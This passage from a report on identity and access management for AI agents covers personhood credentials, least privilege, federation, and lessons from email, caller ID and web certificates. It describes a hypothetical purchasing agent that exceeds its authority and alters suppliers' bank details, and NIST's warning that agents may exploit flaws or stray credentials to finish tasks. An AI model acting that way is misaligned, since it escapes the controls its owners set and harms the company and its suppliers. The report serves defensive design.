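He and colleagues suggest choosing between these designs by asking whether companies or the state pose the greater threat to users. They favour escrow where companies are the greater threat and user-held credentials where the state is, but they rule out escrow wherever courts cannot restrain the tracing authority. The test is less helpful to someone who fears both, such as a worker hiding a job search from an employer and a political opinion from the government. It is also harder to apply across borders. He and colleagues argue that a country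 with strong courts should reject tracing requests from a country without them unless the requests meet the receiving country's legal standards. They predict that the agent economy will split between these two kinds of country.

### Proving only that a person is there

Some services don't need to be able to identify their users. A discussion forum, for example, may only need to stop one person from opening a thousand accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else.

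An issuer, such as a tax office, gives each eligible person at most one credential after a check that is hard for AI to fake, such as an in-person appointment. The user keeps the credential on her own device. When she joins a forum, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she has a valid credential without revealing which one. She also receives a pseudonym that works only on that forum. If she tries to sign up again, the forum can recognise the pseudonym and refuse. She has a different pseudonym on another site, and the two sites cannot link the pseudonyms even with the issuer's help.

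This allows a forum to ban someone without learning who she is. Businesses cannot do that with China's identity layer, because a banned user can register a new agent and return. Personhood credentials also limit what a fraudster gains by paying a stand-in, because the stand-in can supply only one account on each site that allows one per person. In the Chinese system, someone who passes the identity check once can register any number of agents.

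The holder of a personhood credential could let an agent use their account, so the credential does not prove that a person is operating it. A site could still use the credential to limit how many agents each person runs. But the credential does not identify anyone a defrauded customer could sue, so it suits forums better than payments. Adler and colleagues also warn that people without a credential could lose access to services, and that issuers could gain too much power. They worry more that institutions overwhelmed by AI-driven deception will create identity systems that link people's legal names to everything they do online. They cite a proposal by Chinese authorities for a national online identity system as an example of the pressure for such systems.

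### How much to record

All of these designs leave open how often an agent should prove its identity. Proving it more often gives better evidence but less privacy. The table below applies the options to the hotel case.

| Agent proves its identity | What the hotel could show | What the hotel could link |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Only what its ordinary logs contain | Nothing through the identity system |
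| Once per session | The booking agent connected at 14:02 | The agent's visits |
| With every call, meaning each request to the service | The same agent placed both room orders | Every request the agent makes over time |
| In every message | The agent sent these exact words | Every request, together with signed proof of what it said |

China's identity layer checks every call to services that require proof, and other services may accept calls without proof. The services keep the records, and courts can demand them. He and colleagues had not decided whether agents would also sign the content of their messages.

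Signed messages between the two agents would be the most useful evidence in the hotel dispute. But the signatures would be useful only if someone kept the messages, and a message that states the $200 limit might also reveal why the user is travelling.

A service can require different levels of identification for different actions. The hotel could let agents search for rooms without proving who they are and require a signature only on the final order. The order would need to state the price, the number of rooms and the refund terms, but it could leave out the traveller's medical condition and her job interview.

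## Managing AI agents as accounts inside a company

A company that runs an AI agent has to manage it for as long as the agent exists. Companies already do something similar for employees. When someone joins, the company adds them to a directory, gives them a login and decides which systems they can open. When they leave, it closes the account. The software and procedures for this are called identity and access management, and vendors are now extending them to agents.

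### Why agents fit service accounts badly

A non-human identity is any digital identity that does not belong to a human user. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) includes API tokens, devices, automated workflows, AI agents and service accounts in this category. A service account is a login for a program. A program that copies the payroll database every night might have one, with permission to read that database and write to one backup disk. Those permissions can stay the same for years because the program's task does not change.

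Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* contrasts a service account, which connects one program to one system on fixed terms, with an agent, which picks its tools while it runs. Because an agent chooses its own steps, whoever sets up its account cannot list in advance all the access it will need, so the easy course is to grant too much.

An agent may also work for more than one person, such as Ana in purchasing and Ben in marketing. If its account can do whatever either of them may do, Ben can get the agent to approve a contract that he could not approve himself. A safer rule allows an action only if both the agent and its current user may take it, but a service can apply this rule only if each request identifies both. According to *Governing AI Agents in Okta, Ping, SailPoint, and Saviynt*, a comparison by the consultancy IDMWORKS, the identity company Okta has a product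 that keeps the two identities separate.

Agents can also create other agents. Staff who approve each service account by hand cannot keep up with an agent that starts ten helpers for a task and closes them a minute later. If the helpers share their parent's account instead, the company cannot tell which helper did what.

### One purchasing agent, from registration to removal

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reads purchase requests, checks suppliers' terms and places orders. A team in a hurry gives it an existing service account with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority, contracts awarded without competition and renewals at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details while supposedly fixing data, and the finance system approved the changes automatically.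 Proper account management could have prevented some of this damage and made the rest easier to investigate.

#### Registration

Registration gives the agent its own entry in the company's directory. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* recommends a template for each class of agent that states its purpose, permissions, access conditions and owner. With a template, every new purchasing agent, for example, starts with the same limits, and a hurried team has less reason to reuse an old account. Registration also gives the company a list of agents to check when something goes wrong.

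The list will be incomplete if employees can start agents without telling anyone. In the NIST post *Back to the Future* (August 2026), Fisher and Galluzzo warn about agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's own account. Such an agent can do whatever the employee can, and the company struggles to keep a central register. Some products therefore search for unregistered agents. According to Agent Security Index's product directory *Agent identity & authorization* (2026), one from BeyondTrust looks for them on employees' machines and distinguishes their actions from the user's.

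Directory entries also go out of date. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions, tools and credentials can all change while the underlying model stays the same. An agent registered to sort purchase requests might later gain a tool for editing supplier records. Unless that change triggers a new approval, the agent's entry will no longer match what it can do.

#### A named sponsor

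A sponsor is an employee who is responsible for an agent. The sponsor decides whether the company still needs the agent and is the person to contact when it misbehaves. Bradshaw's agent had no sponsor, so no one was responsible for noticing its odd orders. The sponsor does not have to be a user of the agent. For example, the head of purchasing might sponsor an agent that Ana and Ben both use.

Sponsors change jobs and can easily leave agents behind with no one responsible for them. A company can guard against this by refusing to close an employee's account until someone else has taken over that person's agents. It is harder to prevent one manager from sponsoring hundreds of agents in name only, knowing little about any of them. Entrust, which sells identity checks, recommends verifying the human owner with biometrics. This would help against impostors, but it wouldn't ensure that the real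 owner knows what the agents are doing.

#### Minimum permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, an account has only the permissions its task requires. The purchasing agent needs to read requests and create orders, but not to edit bank details. Without permission to edit them, its data "fix" would have failed, regardless of why the agent attempted it.

Like "make bookings" in the hotel case, a scope such as "create orders" sets no limit on price. NIST points to an extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets an application ask for a more detailed permission. A permission for the purchasing agent might look like this:

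```
{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "category": "office supplies",
  "limit": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "500.00" }
}
```

The finance system uses the "type" field to interpret the other fields, which each service can define for itself. It must then compare every order with the limit. It can also pass the decision to a separate policy system through AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation. The finance system sends the agent's identity, the proposed action and the item concerned, and receives a yes or no. The company can then change a rule in one place instead of in every application.

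Even detailed permissions leave gaps. The agent could place ten orders of €490, each within its limit, and spend €4,900. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that individually authorised steps can add up to a result that nobody approved. A monthly spending limit would prevent this, but someone has to foresee the problem and write the rule. NIST adds that a tightly limited agent may still exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access.

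#### Short-lived credentials

Many agents carry fixed API keys, which work until someone cancels them. NIST notes that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Under just-in-time access, an agent receives permission when a task starts and loses it when the task ends. Kurtz and Krawiecka use "zero standing privilege" for the strict version, in which an agent holds no access rights between tasks.

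One way to issue such credentials is SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software. Programs that use it don't need stored passwords. When a program requests an identity, the issuing system checks facts about it, such as which machine and cloud account it is running on. If these match the company's records, the system issues a certificate or token that soon expires.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft but do little against an attacker who has hijacked the agent itself, because the agent can keep requesting new ones. Some outside services accept only fixed keys, which the company must store. A product from Aembit keeps credentials for other services outside the agent, so a manipulated agent has no key to reveal. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

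#### Logs and approvals

After the incident in Bradshaw's example, investigators have chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which clearly shows what happened by itself. A better log would record the agent, its current user, the permission it relied on and the result of each action. Delegation tokens can identify the agent and the user, provided the agent has not logged in as Ana.

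The company could also make the agent ask the user for approval before each order. But NIST warns that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading, and such an approval is poor evidence that the user wanted the order. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding someone's phone with login prompts until the person taps "approve". An agent could also use its requests to obtain the user's password. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent request information from its user in the middle of a task, although the protocol warns against using this feature for sensitive information.

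AI companies are working on "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions in advance. Ana might approve a week's orders together, and the agent would need her approval again only to buy something else. The user is interrupted less often, but each approval covers more, so a careless one can do more damage.

#### Review, suspension and removal

In a periodic review, the sponsor checks whether the agent still needs each of its permissions. Without such reviews, accounts tend to collect permissions that nobody takes away. But reviews work slowly, and an annual one would come too late to stop Bradshaw's agent, which does its damage in two weeks. A reviewer who looks only at the list of permissions will also miss an agent that misuses one it properly holds, such as permission to renew contracts.

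Suspending an agent's account disables it but keeps its records, while removing the account ends the agent's access for good. Both are easier if the agent has its own identity. Since October 2026, Aembit's product has given each employee's personal agent a separate identity tied to the employee, which the company can revoke while the employee keeps working. The company may need to do this urgently after an outsider complains.

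A change in the directory does not automatically reach every system the agent uses. A token issued before an agent is suspended may keep working until it expires, unless the service checks whether the token is still valid. An API key for a supplier's website works until someone cancels it with the supplier. The SCIM standard can pass account changes from a company's directory to other services, but only those that support it. A credential that still works after its agent or owner has gone is called orphaned. Thieves can use an orphaned credential, and NIST warns that another agent can too if it comes across the credential while looking for a way to finish its task.

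### How common unmanaged agents are

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell identity software, such as Okta. *AI Identity Security Compliance Checklist* (Okta, 2026) cites the company's own survey, which found that 91% of organisations deploy autonomous agents and nearly half lack formal oversight. The finding is plausible, but it gives little idea of how dangerous the unsupervised agents are. An agent that summarises public news needs less oversight than one that can pay suppliers.

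Evidence on over-broad permissions is less specific to agents because it also covers ordinary software. Infosys cites a 2025 industry survey in which machine identities outnumbered people by more than 80 to 1, and nearly half had sensitive or privileged access. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found a ratio of 144 to 1. The ratios may differ because of different samples or ways of counting. Having many accounts isn't a fault in itself, and privileged access isn't always excessive, since a backup program has to read sensitive data.

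The most relevant figure comes from Otsuka and colleagues, who report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. Such keys often give broad access, and a company cannot cancel one agent's key without cutting off the others that use it. These figures support the view that companies have deployed agents faster than they have learned to manage them, but they do not measure how many credentials outlive their agents, how often unmanaged agents cause losses, or how much harm has resulted.

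### NIST's advice and its unfinished project

NIST's August post argues that most of these faults are old. Security staff have spent decades telling people not to share passwords, leave keys in files or grant more access than a task requires. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding these to the user or system that operates it. Credentials should be short-lived, limited to a narrow task and valid only at the intended service. Agents on employees' computers should run in a sandbox that restricts which files and programs they can reach. Companies should ask for human approval rarely enough that people still read the requests.

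NIST considers existing identity standards the foundation for future agent protocols. Otsuka and colleagues disagree, arguing that identity systems designed for people can't be extended to agents, because agents can be copied, can change their configuration and can behave differently when given the same input. They want identity systems for agents to be designed from first principles.

The disagreement is smaller inside a company than it looks. Bradshaw's agent went wrong because it had a borrowed account and permission to edit bank details, and a company can correct both with tools it already has. Waiting for a new design would leave those faults in place. Otsuka and colleagues have a stronger case where agents pass work to one another across several companies, or where an agent misuses a permission it needs. NIST itself says current standards will have to evolve.

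The post belongs to a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper, proposed the project in February. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk on 10 November. A second NIST post on 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed the August post's list of bad practices with principles for designing better systems.

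NIST's project has not yet produced a tested, working example for companies to copy, and the programme note describes the demonstration as "planned". NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, has a summary of the comments, a collection of resources and an invitation to comment further. (The page writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) A draft project description is still to come. For now, companies can follow the advice in the August post.

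The project's planned scope is also narrower than its title suggests. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of the concept paper by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project does not aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might.

### When the agent leaves the company

A supplier that receives an order from the purchasing agent cannot look the agent up in the buyer's directory. The buyer can state in a signed credential that the agent is registered, has a sponsor and may spend €500, but the supplier needs a reason to trust the signer.

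In federation, one organisation accepts credentials from another's directory. Both must know which keys to trust and agree on what the credentials mean. Companies have long used federation to let employees log in to outside services with their work accounts. SAML, an older federation standard, assumes a person is at a browser, and Otsuka and colleagues judge that it fails for agents.

A newer method, which has the unwieldy name Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, is better suited to them. NIST lists it among the emerging standards, and Okta's product can use it. If Ana's agent wants to order from a supplier, it works roughly as follows:

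1. Ana logs in to the agent through her company's identity system.
2. The agent asks the identity system for a statement addressed to the supplier's ordering service.
3. The identity system checks the company's rules and signs a statement that identifies Ana and the agent's software.
4. The agent presents the statement to the supplier's authorisation server, which checks the signature and issues its own access token.

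The last step works only if the supplier's server already trusts the identity system at Ana's company. That is realistic for a regular supplier with a contract, but the step would not help the agent buy from a shop that has never heard of the company.

A trusted signature also does not guarantee that the buyer manages its agents well. The agent's sponsor may never read the logs, or the buyer may call an agent "approved" after a five-minute check. If the buyer suspends the agent, the supplier may keep accepting its orders until the current token expires. The two companies would need to agree on such matters separately, for example in their contract.

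Differences between identity products for agents add to the difficulty. Otsuka and colleagues found that these products use incompatible credential formats, rely on different authorities and represent delegation differently. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said federal agencies did not yet have a unified system for establishing agents' identity.

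Agents that work for private individuals usually aren't listed in any company directory. NIST says that businesses have little or no control over these agents' identities and may be unable to tell an agent from its user, especially if the user has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to log in without passwords, is looking at agent credentials that are bound to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage.

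Separate agreements also become unmanageable as the number of organisations grows. If 1,000 buyers each had to arrange trust with 1,000 suppliers, they would need a million arrangements. They would need only 2,000 if they all trusted a common body that checked each organisation once.

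## What email, caller ID and web certificates show about proving identity

Email, the telephone network and the web all had to let strangers identify each other without a separate agreement for every pair. In each, engineers added proof of identity to a system already in wide use. Domain owners vouch for email messages, phone companies for calls, and certificate authorities for websites.

### A forged email

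Suppose a fraudster emails a hotel guest asking her to pay $460 into a new bank account. The "From" line shows bookings@grandhotel.example, but the sender's software can put any address there. The fraudster owns a different domain, cheapmail.example, and sends the message from his own server.

Under Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of names, to publish a list of the servers that may send the domain's mail. The guest's mail provider checks whether the sending server is on this list. But SPF uses the domain in a return address that mail servers exchange, which the guest doesn't normally see. The fraudster puts cheapmail.example there, adds his own server to that domain's list and passes the check.

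DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks the message's content. The sending server signs the message, and the guest's email provider verifies the signature using the public key in the DNS records of the domain that the signature names. The fraudster signs as cheapmail.example, so the message passes this check too.

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) requires a domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the domain in the "From" line. A message that passed only for cheapmail.example therefore fails if its "From" line shows grandhotel.example. The hotel can ask email providers to do nothing about messages that fail ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"), but providers can ignore the published request.

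| Message | SPF and DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|
| Real message from grandhotel.example | Pass for grandhotel.example | Pass |
| Forged message with the hotel's address | Pass for cheapmail.example | Fail |
| Message from grandhote1.example, a lookalike domain the fraudster has bought | Pass for grandhote1.example | Pass |

A lookalike domain passes the check because the fraudster does own it. Herr and Levine (2026), in the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, leave lookalike domains out of scope and state that a pass implies nothing about the value of the message or the domain's owner. DMARC avoids third parties and advance agreements so that it can work across the whole internet, which means that nobody checks who the owner is.

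#### What the bulk-sender rules changed

Adoption was slow at first where nobody required it. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to use all three standards and to move to "reject" within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among these agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months.

Large mail providers can put similar pressure on everyone else. Google first required some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses, and says in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that this rule cut unauthenticated messages by 75%. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders. Google's version requires anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record and make at least one of the two checks match the "From" line. Mail that fails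 authentication may go to spam or be refused, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, and Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025.

The rules greatly reduced unauthenticated email. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. Valimail sells email authentication, but the figures come from Google, which receives the mail.

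The rules did much less to get domain owners to ask for forged mail to be refused, because a DMARC policy of "none" satisfies the rules. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, scanned a million popular domains in July and found that 458,467 had a DMARC record. The owners of only 46.9% of those domains asked providers to quarantine or reject all failing mail, a slightly smaller share than a month earlier. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, contained only the policy "none". Beyond the popular domains, *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found even SPF on only 56.5% of 12 million domains.

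Some domain owners have good reason to hesitate before setting a DMARC policy of "reject", which could block legitimate mail. Such mail can fail DMARC, particularly after a mailing list has passed it on. But many of the copied records don't request the reports that would help an owner find these problems.

#### The fraud that remains

Email authentication is now normal, but malicious mail is still common. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, reports that 89.3% of scanned messages passed DMARC in the third quarter of 2026. Cloudflare classed 10.7% of messages as malicious, up from 5.4% a year earlier. These separate measures do not show how much of the malicious mail passed DMARC.

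Older studies looked at that overlap. According to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024), the security company Darktrace examined 17.8 million phishing emails and found that 62% passed DMARC. Cloudflare's *2023 Phishing Threats Report* (2023) found that 89% of unwanted messages passed at least one of SPF, DKIM or DMARC. That count would include the fraudster's first message, even though DMARC caught it. Both companies sell email filters, so they benefit from showing that authentication isn't enough. Still, a fraudster who controls his own domain can pass all three checks.

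DMARC still makes the hotel's exact address harder to forge, and a provider that keeps receiving complaints about grandhote1.example can block that domain without harming the hotel.

### Caller ID and the phone companies that vouch for it

A caller's phone system supplies the number that appears on the recipient's screen, so a scammer can display a bank's number. Under STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for calls over internet-based phone networks, the caller's phone company signs a token containing the number, the company's name and one of three grades, then sends it with the call. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with a public key. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes how these standards work.

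The grade, called an attestation level, states how much the signing company knows about its customer.

| Level | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A, full | It put the call on the network, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number |
| B, partial | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the right to use the number |
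| C, gateway | It does not know who made the call, often because the call came from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

To sign calls, a phone company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities. An industry body sets the rules and can take away a company's right to obtain certificates. The certificate shows which company signed the call, but the grade is that company's own claim about a paying customer. Recipients' phone companies feed the grades into software that blocks or labels suspicious calls, and investigators use the signatures to trace calls back to their source.

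#### A mandate with gaps

US law has required phone companies to adopt the system since the TRACED Act of 2019. They have been deploying it for roughly five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026). The regulator's last major deadline passed in June 2023.

More than two-fifths of calls in one large sample still arrive unsigned. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, counts the calls that hundreds of its customers receive from other phone companies. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the signed share at 54.8%, the highest the company has recorded. Calls signed with an A made up 33.8% of the total, up from 25.7% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), and the shares signed with a B or a C also rose. Among the largest US phone companies, 84% of calls were already signed in the first half of 2025, according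 to TNS (2025), which supplies call-screening services.

Much of the gap comes from smaller companies with older equipment. The signature travels only over internet-based networks, so a call that crosses even one older link arrives without it. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects, but does not prove, that some phone companies choose such routes on purpose to hide which calls they signed.

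#### Why signed robocalls persist

The grades help somewhat in identifying robocalls. In TransNexus's August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% with a B and 7.8% with a C. But the ten phone companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71% of those calls an A.

Some of these grades are wrong. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 robocalls that used a false number and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's claim to have the right to use the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half carried an A or a B.

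Other A grades may be correct even when the call is illegal. A robocaller can lease a number in its own name and place an illegal sales call from it. The call qualifies for an A because the phone company knows the customer and has verified the number.

Phone companies also earn money from the calls they carry, so a careless company has little reason to turn customers away. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, told the regulator that 25 phone companies accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. If the same is true of illegal calls generally, expelling a few companies could stop many of them. But the regulator's robocall database lists 10,872 companies, and the owner of an expelled company can try to return under a new name.

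In May 2026 the FCC proposed making phone companies check the companies whose calls they accept, including their owners, addresses and past investigations. It also proposed detailed conditions for each grade. It blames false grades on both vague criteria and dishonest companies. Clearer criteria would help a phone company that misunderstood the rules, but a dishonest one will stop giving false grades only if other companies refuse its calls.

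### Web certificates and the least careful authority

When the guest opens grandhotel.example, the site presents a certificate for its domain name and proves it holds the matching private key. Her browser accepts the certificate if the signature leads back to an authority on a list built into the browser or operating system. Otherwise, it shows a full-page warning.

For most certificates, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. It might ask the applicant to place a random code on the site and then look for it. Software can do this in seconds, which is much easier than establishing who runs the hotel.

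The system's weakness is that almost any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any domain. Even if the hotel chooses a careful authority, guests' browsers will also accept a certificate in the hotel's name from a careless one.

#### The DigiNotar breach

In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one that worked for Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public.

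In August, someone used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. Chrome detected the false certificate because Google had built a list of its own sites' legitimate keys into the browser. A user in Iran saw the warning and reported it, which exposed the attack about seven weeks after the certificate was issued. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, and it went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had to replace the DigiNotar certificates on its own websites.

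#### Public logs

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which makes false certificates easier to discover. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to including the certificate, and the site sends these timestamps to visitors' browsers. Chrome has required them for all newly issued certificates since April 2018.

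A log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single hash covers the whole log. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash. Anyone who has kept an earlier final hash can ask for proof that the current log still contains every entry that hash covered.

The hotel can now search the logs for certificates in its name, or pay a service to do so. If it finds one it didn't request, it can have the certificate revoked and complain to the browser makers. The logs don't stop a false certificate from working before it is revoked, and they help only if someone checks them. The agent identity platform from CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud also has a tamper-resistant log, which could help an operator find agents registered falsely in its name.

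#### Browser makers as enforcers

Browser makers can ruin an authority's business by removing it from their lists. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would phase out trust in certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, after a series of wrongly issued certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business. In 2024 Google cited years of compliance failures when it announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. Entrust sold its public certificate business the following year and now sells identity checks for AI agents.

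In both cases Google gave website owners time to switch, because cutting off a large authority immediately would have broken many innocent sites. An authority that signs for a large part of the web is therefore harder to punish than DigiNotar was. Agent issuers could gain the same protection if a few of them came to dominate.

#### Free certificates that expire sooner

Certificates once cost money and took time to install, which kept many small sites from using them. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that opened to the public in late 2015, issues them automatically and for free. It reported in February 2020 that 81% of page loads worldwide used encrypted connections, up from 58% in June 2017. Chrome had meanwhile begun to label unencrypted sites "Not secure", so free certificates were not the only cause of the increase.

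Automation also makes short-lived certificates practical. Since March 2026, new web certificates have been valid for at most 200 days, down from 398. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Browsers don't reliably check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, so a short lifetime limits how long someone can misuse a stolen or false one. Short lifetimes limit the misuse of agents' credentials in the same way.

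Web certificates don't keep fraudsters off the web. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, reported that 83% of phishing sites used encrypted connections in early 2021. The sites' operators qualified for certificates because they controlled the domains.

Checking the legal identity behind a site did not solve the problem either. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained a certificate that made browsers display the company's name. The well-known payment company Stripe is registered in another state. Carroll's certificate was accurate, but a customer who saw the name could easily have mistaken his company for the payment company. Chrome and Firefox stopped prominently displaying company names from certificates in 2019.

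### Certificates about how an agent behaves

If a verified name is not enough, an independent body could certify the agent's conduct. Chan and colleagues suggest claims that such certificates could include, some of which are much easier to check than others.

| Claim about the booking agent | How someone could check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It can reach only the booking and payment tools | Inspect its permissions and try other tools | The operator adds a tool the next day |
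| A person approves every payment above $200 | Attempt larger payments and see whether they stop | The person approves them without reading |
| It deletes guests' passport details after use | Give it test details, then search its memory and storage | A copy remains with another company |
| It resists commands hidden in web pages | Run a set of known attacks | A new attack works, or retraining weakens the agent |
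| It will never exceed a user's budget | No test of the agent alone can establish this | An untested situation produces a different result |

The claims about tools and payment approval are easiest to verify because they concern the systems around the agent. If the payment service rejects any payment above $200 without approval, the limit holds whatever the agent tries to do. The last claim is harder to verify because it is a prediction about the agent's behaviour in every future situation. Chan and colleagues warn that certifying such properties could create a false sense of security.

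Some checks would also be intrusive. An auditor might need an agent's full history to confirm that it has never dealt with a particular other agent. An accurate certificate can also describe a different agent from the one presenting it. The hotel needs to know that the certificate describes the copy it is dealing with, in its current form, and many users may modify their agents after an audit.

A counterparty can sometimes check the agent's work instead. A company that buys code from a programming agent can test the code without knowing how reliable the agent is in general. The hotel can check that an order is complete and the payment has cleared, but it cannot tell from the order whether the agent will later delete a guest's passport details.

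#### The TRUSTe study

Websites have already tried certificates for good conduct. TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, awarded a privacy seal that sites could display next to forms and checkout buttons. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than others.

He compared lists of certified sites with the results of automated tests that a company called SiteAdvisor ran on about half a million popular sites. Its software submitted a different email address to each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed downloads on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

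| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

The sites with seals were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman gives a simple condition for a useful seal, where *P* means probability and the vertical bar means "given that the site is":

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy)

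In his data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have been more suspicious of a site with the seal.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection: untrustworthy sites gain more than others from a seal that is easy to get. TRUSTe relied largely on sites' own statements and collected fees from the sites it certified. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change at any site. The share of untrustworthy sites among its members rose from zero of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour.

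TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and unwanted software, while the seal concerned privacy policies. Edelman answers that visitors saw the seal as a general sign of good practice. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but the result held when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped annual checks more than 1,000 times, and the company settled.

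A stricter seal from BBBOnline did better, with three untrustworthy sites out of 287, or 1.0%. These numbers are too small to be sure the seal helped, and the advantage disappeared among sites with forms or downloads. BBBOnline's more detailed checks led to a backlog, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Anyone who certifies agents will face the same choice between checking carefully and certifying many of them. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising certifiers and making them disclose how they check. Edelman would also make them liable for certificates they issue negligently.

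People could mistake technical labels for a promise of good conduct, even without a certifier's seal. *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, describes a framework for agent identity and delegation with three conformance levels. Level 3 requires managing agents over their whole life and keeping audit records that nobody can alter. A level 3 agent could still book the wrong room, though the mistake would be easier to investigate.

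### What carries over to agents

A verified agent ID would do for a hotel roughly what DMARC does for a mail provider. The hotel could block an operator that had cheated it before, and a fraudster would find it harder to use a reputable operator's name. But the ID would give no assurance that an unfamiliar operator was honest, so treating every verified agent as safe would repeat the mistake of trusting every call with an A-level caller ID attestation.

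The choice of issuers matters as much as the cryptography. If a hotel accepts agent credentials from fifty issuers, a fraudster needs to fool only the most careless one. Public logs would help operators discover false credentials, but someone must also have the power to remove bad issuers, as browser makers do for the web. The phone system's industry body has a similar power over phone companies, yet the FCC still finds many bad companies on the network.

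Penalties from receivers drove much of the adoption, and senders often did no more than the penalty required. When Google demanded a DMARC record, many senders published one with the policy "none". A website that demanded only a signed request from each agent could likewise get valid signatures from operators that nobody had vetted. Google could enforce its demand because so many people use Gmail. Berezin found that Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of the popular domains that accept email. A single hotel doesn't have that power, and it may lose bookings if it turns agents away.

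The problem is also harder for agents than for domains and phone numbers. A domain can build a reputation over years, but an agent instance may exist for seconds, so its reputation has to attach to the operator or to a particular version of the agent. Software can recheck who controls a domain at any time, but an agent's conduct is harder to check because it depends on its model, instructions and tools, and on what it has just read.

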